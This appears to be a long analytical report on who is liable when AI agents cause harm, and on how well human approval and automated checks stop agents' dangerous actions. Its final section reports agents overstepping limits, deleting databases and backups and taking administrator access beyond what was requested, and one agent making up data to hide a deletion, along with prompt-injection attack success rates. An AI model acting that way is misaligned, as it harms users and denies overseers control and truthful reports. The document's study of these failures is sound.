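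Apparent authority does little to help accident victims. Homeowners whose houses burn down after a bad reconnection never relied on the agent's authority and may not have known that it existed. They might turn instead to the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Darapaneni and colleagues say this rule depends on the employer's control over how the work is done. But it normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and some wrongs require a particular state of mind, such as the intent required by the main American hacking law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in Stanciuc's article that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

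Unlike a human agent, an AI agent also has a developer, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as a "third person in the room" alongside the principal and the agent. The developer can change how the agent behaves with an overnight update that the principal may not notice.

Judges can avoid part of the problem by asking whether the company was careless when it gave the agent a particular tool, since that requires no finding about the agent's mind. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, suits AI better than people commonly assume. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper, which holds that an agent's autonomy should not by itself mean that nobody is responsible.

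Srinivasan (2026) explains that under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not use the defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The court still has to decide which of them should pay.

### Two proposals

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law and the economics of principals and agents. A human agent may know more than the principal, have wide discretion and be disloyal. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and punishment, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret. Kolt also sees a problem with allocating liability by blame, because everyone who designed or operated the agent could argue that it acted autonomously. A more practical approach is to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources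 to repair it.

A vendor with ten employees may be the only company able to fix a flaw in its agent, yet be unable to pay for thirty burnt houses if the flaw causes a fire. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* would make service providers liable, partly because they are often best placed to compensate victims. Victims would then be paid, but the vendor would have little reason to write better software unless the service provider could recover some of the money from the vendor.

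In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the principal orders them. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agent. A manager who wants to delete the records of a fatal outage currently needs a clerk to do it, and the clerk may refuse for fear of prison. An agent has no such fear, so it needs another reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that models can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so nobody has to translate statutes into computer code first.

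A law-following agent would protect against a principal with bad intentions. It would do less to prevent accidents, which usually come from mistakes about the facts during legal actions such as closing a breaker. Legal standards such as "reasonable care" also leave so much to judgement that an agent applying them would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on core parts of criminal and constitutional law, where the answers are often clearer. If the agent still breaks the law, somebody else has to compensate the victims.

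### One fire and four possible defendants

Suppose a windstorm trips one of the grid company's lines at three in the morning, and the agent asks for approval to reconnect it. The line has fallen into dry grass, but a faulty sensor still shows it as sound, and the agent's summary describes it as clear. The shift supervisor, who has received forty requests in the past hour, approves, and the reconnected line starts a fire that destroys thirty houses.

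| Party | What it controlled | How it could deny fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | How the model handles doubtful evidence | It sold a general-purpose model, knew nothing about the breakers, and tested the model as carefully as its competitors do |
| **Agent vendor** | The agent's tools, instructions and summary screen | The agent worked as specified on the data it received, and any bad reasoning came from the developer's model |
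| **Grid company** | The sensors, permissions and staffing | It bought a reputable product, kept an approval checkpoint and could not have foreseen the error |
| **Shift supervisor** | A yes or no to each request | The screen showed nothing wrong, and each request left about 90 seconds to decide |

All four defences could be partly true. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The developer in this example has a strong position. The homeowners would have to show that a company that knew nothing about this grid was careless in its testing, release or safeguards, and nobody has settled what careful testing involves.

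The developer may also have protected itself by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The vendor's contract probably caps its liability too. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that customers will argue that gross negligence removes such caps, for example if an agent told to buy ten chairs orders a thousand. None of these terms bind the homeowners, but they could leave the grid company with nearly the whole bill.

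The grid company has the weakest defence because it decided what the agent could do. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data company Archive360, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that a supplier may share responsibility for a defect, but a business that let the agent into its own systems cannot simply blame the supplier.

Technology suppliers and standards groups disagree about who is responsible for an agent's actions. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI*, an Italian article, compares five sets of guidance. Microsoft holds the customer responsible however the service is supplied, while Amazon's cloud division places final responsibility on whoever assembles the system. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a named "agent owner" who cannot delegate the responsibility. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for one responsible party per component, but describes shared responsibility at the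 highest levels of autonomy. Suppliers have an interest in leaving responsibility with their customers.

Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) say a single incident could lead to claims against several companies, so the homeowners don't have to choose one defendant. But if all four companies have plausible defences, the case could take years.

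### Controls adapted from those for employees

A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes needs a way to prevent them. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, propose adapting the methods companies already use to supervise staff. They begin by distinguishing access from authority. An accountant may have a key to the room where the company keeps its chequebook without having permission to sign cheques. Similarly, an agent's login may give it access to far more than its task requires, so the company should specify what the agent may do with that access.

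A written rule and the threat of dismissal may be enough to keep an employee within limits. For an agent, Chandrasekhar and colleagues would add technical permissions, approval gates, monitoring and logs. They would also periodically test any agent with significant authority, under realistic conditions and under attack, to see whether it follows restrictions, protects sensitive information, defers to human approval and resists attempts to expand its authority. Companies can repeat these tests as often as they like, though few would regularly try to trick an employee into theft.

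If the agent exceeds its authority, the company can narrow its permissions, retrain it, suspend it or withdraw it, though none of this deters an agent the way discipline deters an employee. The controls can also help the company show in court that it took reasonable care. That creates some temptation to keep impressive records of tests that would never catch a serious fault.

### What American enforcers have begun

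American authorities have started to use existing law against AI developers, after agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC uses subpoenas to collect evidence, and issuing one does not amount to accusing a company of breaking the law.

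California has gone further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI became a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and that it misled people about safety. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

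The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a judge counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of that size. A judge could count violations differently and set a much larger penalty, but for now the possible court orders look more important than the fines.

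Neither action will settle who pays for the fire in the grid example, because both concern developers' conduct and the fire also involves a vendor and an operator. Both also depend on consumer protection and nuisance laws written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare relying on such laws to repeatedly patching bad code, and would prefer a new expert agency. Supporters of the fourth view can reply that broad laws at least let an enforcer act within months.

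### Losses larger than the company

Liability gives a company no reason to worry about losses beyond what it can pay. Suppose the grid company is worth $2 billion and its agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $10 billion blackout. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent twice that much expected harm.

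This has happened with wildfires. California can hold utilities liable for property damage their equipment causes, even if they were not negligent. The rule did not prevent a series of fires, and in January 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy, facing possible liabilities of more than $30 billion.

The usual reply is compulsory insurance. Operators of American nuclear plants must buy private insurance and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion. Insurers would also, in effect, do part of the regulator's job. With their own money at risk, they would have reason to inspect an agent's permissions, and might charge less if the agent could not reconnect power lines in high wind.

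Insurers would also share some of the regulator's ignorance, because they set prices from past losses and agents have little history on critical systems. A thousand copies of one agent could also fail at the same time, whereas insurers prefer accidents that happen separately. A market has started to form, and *Acting with AI* (2026) cites a policy for small businesses that the insurer HSB introduced in March 2026. But Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) finds that existing policies are more likely to help the victim of a rogue agent than the company that ran it. The company's professional cover generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which may be hard to identify when the agent acted independently.

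Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks the law needs to change before liability can restrain agents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes too large to compensate. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money to do so. The proposal is clever, but it depends on a court's estimate of how close an accident came to catastrophe.

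### Harm to outsiders

The developer, vendor and grid company can divide losses between them by contract, but the people who lose their homes or electricity are not parties to those contracts. Their protection under the general law depends heavily on the kind of harm. After the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase sued the utility Con Edison. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court rejected his claim even though Con Edison had been grossly negligent. The landlord, not the tenant, was the customer for the stair lighting, and the judges wanted to avoid crushing liability.

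Strict liability would help outsiders by making a company pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. American courts already apply it to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes adding advanced AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to do this under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Calo adds, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

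In Europe, a new product liability directive that covers software applies from 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation.

Strict liability could sometimes make a company too cautious. The company would pay whenever its agent made a harmful mistake, but perhaps not when a slow human response let a fault spread. It would then have a reason to keep a person in charge even where the agent was safer.

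### Proof and logging

Victims still have to prove what caused the harm, and most of the evidence belongs to the companies they are suing. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient who receives the wrong medicine after several companies' agents have diagnosed the illness, written the prescription and dispensed the drug. Each company has a log that shows its own system working properly, and no log records what one agent passed to the next. The cause becomes harder to prove as more agents are involved. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes one task spread across thousands of subagents, whose decisions no human could easily reconstruct.

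Srinivasan therefore wants policymakers to require traceability before serious harms force courts to improvise. For the grid company, a useful log would record the sensor reading, the agent's request, the screen the supervisor saw and the command that reached the breaker, with the time of each. A company that expects a lawsuit may prefer to keep poor records, so the requirement needs a penalty. Courts could, for example, presume fault when a required record is missing.

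Victims do not always need to know what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could reasonably infer fault from the event alone. The same inference would help the homeowners prove that something went wrong with the reconnection, but the court would still have to decide whether to blame the sensor, the agent or the model.

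### The employee who takes the blame

The shift supervisor is the easiest person to blame for the fire because the log records who approved the request. But the supervisor didn't choose the sensor or the screen, or decide that one person should answer forty requests an hour. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight counts only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. This supervisor had the authority but not the time or the correct information.

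Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware proposes a fairer rule in ITPro's article, under which whoever owns the process is accountable, even if someone else was closer to the mistake. The executive who approved the agent's role would answer for its design, and the supervisor only for decisions they were really able to make. Britain has made a similar change for cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface.

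Some critics want executives to face personal penalties because shareholders bear a company's fines. Arthur Goldstuck, who heads the research firm World Wide Worx, told ITWeb that only serious consequences such as jail time would work. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make companies criminally and civilly liable if their agents hack others. Pacific Gas and Electric's 2020 guilty plea shows why critics doubt that punishing the company is enough. The company admitted 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire and was fined about $3.5 million, but no executive went to prison.

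Personal penalties would get executives' attention, but they could also encourage a company to name a junior manager as the agent's official owner. The law would have to require that the owner can change the agent's permissions, pay for more staff and switch the agent off. Prison should also depend on proof that the executive ignored a known danger. Otherwise the executive, like the supervisor, would be punished for a failure that nobody at that level could have seen.

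### What the grid company would choose

Under this view, the grid company, not a regulator, would write its table of permissions, probably with its insurer. It would keep out any agent whose owner it could not identify. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, warns that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner, which is a serious gap for a power grid.

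The limits a power company set on its agent would depend on what local law made the company pay for. If it had to pay for every fire its equipment started, it would probably forbid the agent to reconnect lines in dry, windy weather, or have someone inspect the line first. Either limit would be sensible, and the company would set it without an official having to devise it.

Cutting power to a district is different because, where courts protect utilities from most blackout claims, the company would lose little by cutting off the wrong neighbourhood. Liability would then give it the least reason to be careful with the action that could harm the most people. Legislators could make the company pay for wrongful cuts, but if it paid nothing for failing to prevent a wider blackout, it would be safest if the agent never cut power. To correct this, legislators would have to decide how much the company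 should pay for each kind of mistake, which requires much of the knowledge about power grids that regulators supposedly lack.

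## Does human approval stop dangerous actions?

The effectiveness of an approval checkpoint depends on how often reviewers refuse the dangerous requests they see. This rate is *d* in the formula for when approval is worthwhile, and the example assumed it was 90%. In the largest direct test so far, the rate was 13.6%.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about its coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

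Only 143 testers blocked the command. An automated check that Anthropic offers in place of user approval blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

That decline looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, since testers who had barely started still missed five in six.

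Simon Willison, an independent software developer, pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. People caught only six of those 116, so putting a human reviewer behind the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

There are good reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The testers worked in an artificial setting and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, although one with a deadline might not. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check could have scored 100% by blocking every command. But the artificial setting would need to have a very large effect to explain the gap between 13.6% and the 90% in the earlier example.

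### What users do with real requests

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. This is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. They probably think harder about plans, but they may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous.

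Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. A company may therefore require human approval even though its employees have turned it off.

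*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without revealing what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

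Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded the damage in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the automated check.

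Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages do not measure how often agents cause harm in general. The comparison between them is also uncertain, because users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen differently for different work. If the safety systems flagged sessions in which the check blocked something, those sessions would also have lowered the check's percentage, because the harm never happened.

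Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer examining one change to a payment system is doing something quite different from a tester answering a sixtieth prompt, and an 11% miss rate is too high when a miss could take the system down. But the experiment did not test careful review of a single change, so the advice rests on judgement.

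### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

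Both can rise together because refusing a request and interrupting are two ways to stop an agent. Someone who approves each step can refuse one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn off step-by-step approval, interrupting is the main way left to intervene.

The study does not show whether watching an agent protects people as well as approving its actions, because it counted interruptions but not the accidents they prevented. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Avoiding danger was not among the five most common reasons. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

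Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the August experiment supports it for coding. The conclusion is much harder to extend to a power grid, because nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic examined outside Claude Code was software engineering, where people can test the output before using it. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and the dispute over critical systems is mostly about actions of that kind.

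### Automation bias among trained professionals

One objection to the August experiment is that control-room operators, unlike paid testers, have years of training and know what a mistake can do. Medicine provides the best evidence on whether expertise protects people from automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

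| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the best group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Ten good suggestions were apparently enough to produce this effect, without the fatigue of hundreds of requests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not transfer directly to practice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. The study could therefore overstate or understate the problem, since frequent errors also give people more chances to become suspicious.

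A second mammography study suggests how the bias works. When an AI system missed a cancer, the radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancer, even though they had the full image in front of them. An operator who approves a switching plan from the agent's summary has even less information.

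Some results are less bad. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. They apparently overruled it in most cases, but patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of them.

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and another colleague tested pilots in simulated flights, where they could err by following a wrong automated cue or by missing a problem because there was no automated cue for it. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance did not significantly change the results, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. After an accident, a shift supervisor might likewise honestly testify that the display supported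 the agent's plan when it had not, which is another reason to record what was on the screen.

The closest match to a grid control room is a nuclear one, and there the evidence is more encouraging. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested a common prediction that more automation improves routine work but leaves people worse at coping when the automation fails. Expert operators performed realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator, and the trade-off did not appear. The experiment predates today's AI agents, which can write a persuasive explanation for a bad plan, but it is a good reason not to assume that every trained operator will behave like a tester clicking through prompts.

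### An experiment where people did better

Ordinary people can also do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and still allowed 94% of the necessary actions.

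Much of the difference probably comes from the set-up. There were only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad technical command among dozens of harmless ones. People tend to find what they are looking for more easily when it is common, and on a well-run grid bad requests should be rare. Some of the overreach was also barely harmful, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Most participants approved that call, and without it the blocking rate would have been about 68%.

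Yan also tested whether people do better if they write rules beforehand, as supporters of automated limits would like. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less secure. Engineers who write limits for a grid would have more time and knowledge than these participants. But if a company's rules mostly send decisions to a supervisor, it will still depend largely on approvals made at the time.

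### What this does to the approval formula

In the earlier example, one action in 10,000 causes a $500,000 loss, or $50 per action on average, and a review costs $20. Approval prevents a share *d* of that $50:

| Reviewers | *d* | Loss prevented per action | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier assumption | 0.9 | $45.00 | Yes |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 0.596 | $29.80 | Yes |
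| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 0.17 | $8.50 | No |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 0.136 | $6.80 | No |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $2.50 | No |

The $45 saving from approval depended on reviewers catching nearly every dangerous action. At the testers' catch rate, approval costs more than it saves, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to require it for a wide range of actions.

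The calculation somewhat understates the value of approval, though, because it combines the catch rate of a careless review with the cost of a careful one. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request, which would cost around 13 cents at $60 an hour. If a quick glance costs that little and delays nothing important, a one-in-seven chance of catching a $500,000 error is well worth it. The danger is that the company will treat the glance as a real safeguard and give the agent a more powerful tool because of it.

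High stakes also change the answer. If an error would cost $20 million, even a reviewer with *d* at 0.136 prevents an expected loss of $272 per action, far more than the $20. But almost $1,730 of expected loss remains, so a company with reviewers this poor should ask whether the agent needs the tool.

### How to make approval better

Supporters of approval can fairly reply that these experiments tested bad approval systems. A well-designed control room would not make an operator answer hundreds of cryptic prompts. Several changes could raise *d*.

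The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that referring more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Someone who has approved 300 harmless requests is likely to approve a dangerous one that follows, whereas someone who gets five requests can read each of them. At forty requests an hour, the shift supervisor in the fire example would reach 300 before the end of an eight-hour shift.

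Even if people get fewer requests, each one has to show what matters, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language. This helps only if the explanation is accurate. If the same agent writes both the command and the explanation, one misunderstanding can make both wrong, so for a switching plan, separate software should predict the effect on the network.

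Reviewing a whole plan instead of individual steps also guards against steps that look harmless but add up to harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before approving it, which requires them to engage with its contents, and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but nobody has yet measured how many dangerous plans people approve.

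Expert reviewers should also help, as the very experienced radiologists did, but they need expertise in the specific task. A good programmer may be a poor judge of code in an unfamiliar language, and an IT manager is the wrong person to approve a switching plan. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because two people who look at the same summary can easily make the same mistake. *Check the box!* describes flight-simulator research in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. Pilots did better if the researchers had taught them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system.

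*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, to counter automation bias. An operator would look at the fault, write down which breakers to open, and then compare that answer with the agent's plan. This takes nearly as long as doing the work without an agent, so it suits rare and serious decisions such as cutting power to a district.

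Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people who rarely do a task themselves get worse at judging it. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. For the grid company, this would mean that operators plan some switching without the agent every week, even if the agent is faster, though this practice would be easy to drop when things are going well.

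### Auditing the reviewers

A company has to measure whether human approval works, because it cannot tell from its approval policy. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A very low override rate or very fast responses may mean that people are approving by reflex, or that the agent is good and the requests are easy.

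Trends are more informative than single figures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether people spend as little time on complicated requests as on simple ones. A reviewer who spends four seconds on both a one-step plan and a twenty-step plan is probably not reading the longer one, though neither pattern proves carelessness.

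Planting errors is the most direct test of reviewers because the company already knows the right decision. Weber and Taneja recommend it as a check on an agent's promotion, and the results also provide a local estimate of *d* for the formula. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who start to miss the errors. But the company could easily use the same data to punish people. Reviewers who know the company tracks response times can also wait ten seconds and then click "approve" without reading anything.

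Approvals from tired users can also corrupt an agent trained on them, because the training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but do not show that it has happened. A developer can reduce the risk by checking approvals against an independent measure, such as planted errors, before using them for training.

### The trial that would settle it

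None of the experiments on agents had people supervise an agent on a critical system. A field trial could do this, and grid control rooms would be a good place to run one.

Several companies would let an agent propose switching actions and would randomly assign each shift to one of three arrangements. In the first, operators approve every step. In the second, they approve or edit whole plans. In the third, an automated check reviews every action and operators decide only on the ones it flags. Researchers would occasionally insert a bad request, such as one to energise a line while a crew is working on it. A separate device would stop these requests from reaching the real equipment, even if an operator approved them. Operators would know that tests happen but not when. Airports already do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans.

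The researchers would count how many bad requests each arrangement stopped, how many good ones it refused and how much delay it caused. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 40% one would take roughly 95 planted errors per arrangement, or 285 in all. The errors would have to be rare, or operators would start to expect them. At one error every five shifts, five control rooms working three shifts a day would need about three months, and probably longer because one operator's answers are not independent.

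If operators reviewing plans still caught most errors after a year, the company could reasonably require their approval before a reconnection. If their catch rate fell towards one in seven, it should withhold the tool, or allow it only where a physical lock protects the crew. The trial would have to include a storm season, since an operator who catches nearly everything on a quiet night may do much worse with forty lines down.

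## Do agents stay within the authority they are given?

If reviewers miss many dangerous requests, safety depends heavily on how often agents make them. An agent can exceed its authority without breaking into anything, since its login often allows more than its task requires. Agents overstep for four main reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | How it could happen at the grid company | What would help most |
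|---|---|---|
| **Misreading the instruction** | An operator asks the agent to "clear" an alarm, and it deletes the alarm's history | The agent restates the task before it starts |
| **Misjudging how far an action reaches** | The agent opens a breaker that also feeds a hospital's backup line | Separate software predicts the effects |
| **Manipulation by an outsider** | Hidden text in a contractor's report tells the agent to ignore a sensor | Agents that read outside documents have no control over equipment |
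| **Pursuing a goal against instructions** | The agent reconnects a line it knows is off-limits, to meet a target for restoring power | Limits that the agent cannot alter, and monitoring |

### Deleted databases and misplaced files

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task, but the summary is AI-generated, so its explanation may be unreliable. Whatever the cause, the loss was so severe because the agent could also access the backups. If they had needed a separate login, the company could have restored its data.

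A similar case at the software company Replit in July 2025 is harder to classify. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent had explicit instructions not to alter any code. It deleted a live database anyway and then made up data that hid the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion in a public post that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites. The agent may have lost track of the instructions during a long session. The invented data doesn't settle whether it knowingly disobeyed, because language models also invent data when there is nothing to conceal.

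Sending information to the wrong place can do as much harm as deleting it. OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, ITWeb reports. A user cannot take back an image that a stranger has already copied, even if the upload looked like a routine step in a task.

Anthropic describes three near misses from its own offices, all of which its automated check blocked. In one, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

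The administrator role is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the employee would have got the billing data and nothing would have been harmed that day. But anyone who misused the extra access could have done damage months later. Anthropic selected these examples and gave no total, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

### Manipulation by outsiders

An outsider can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, a method called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automated check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automated reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

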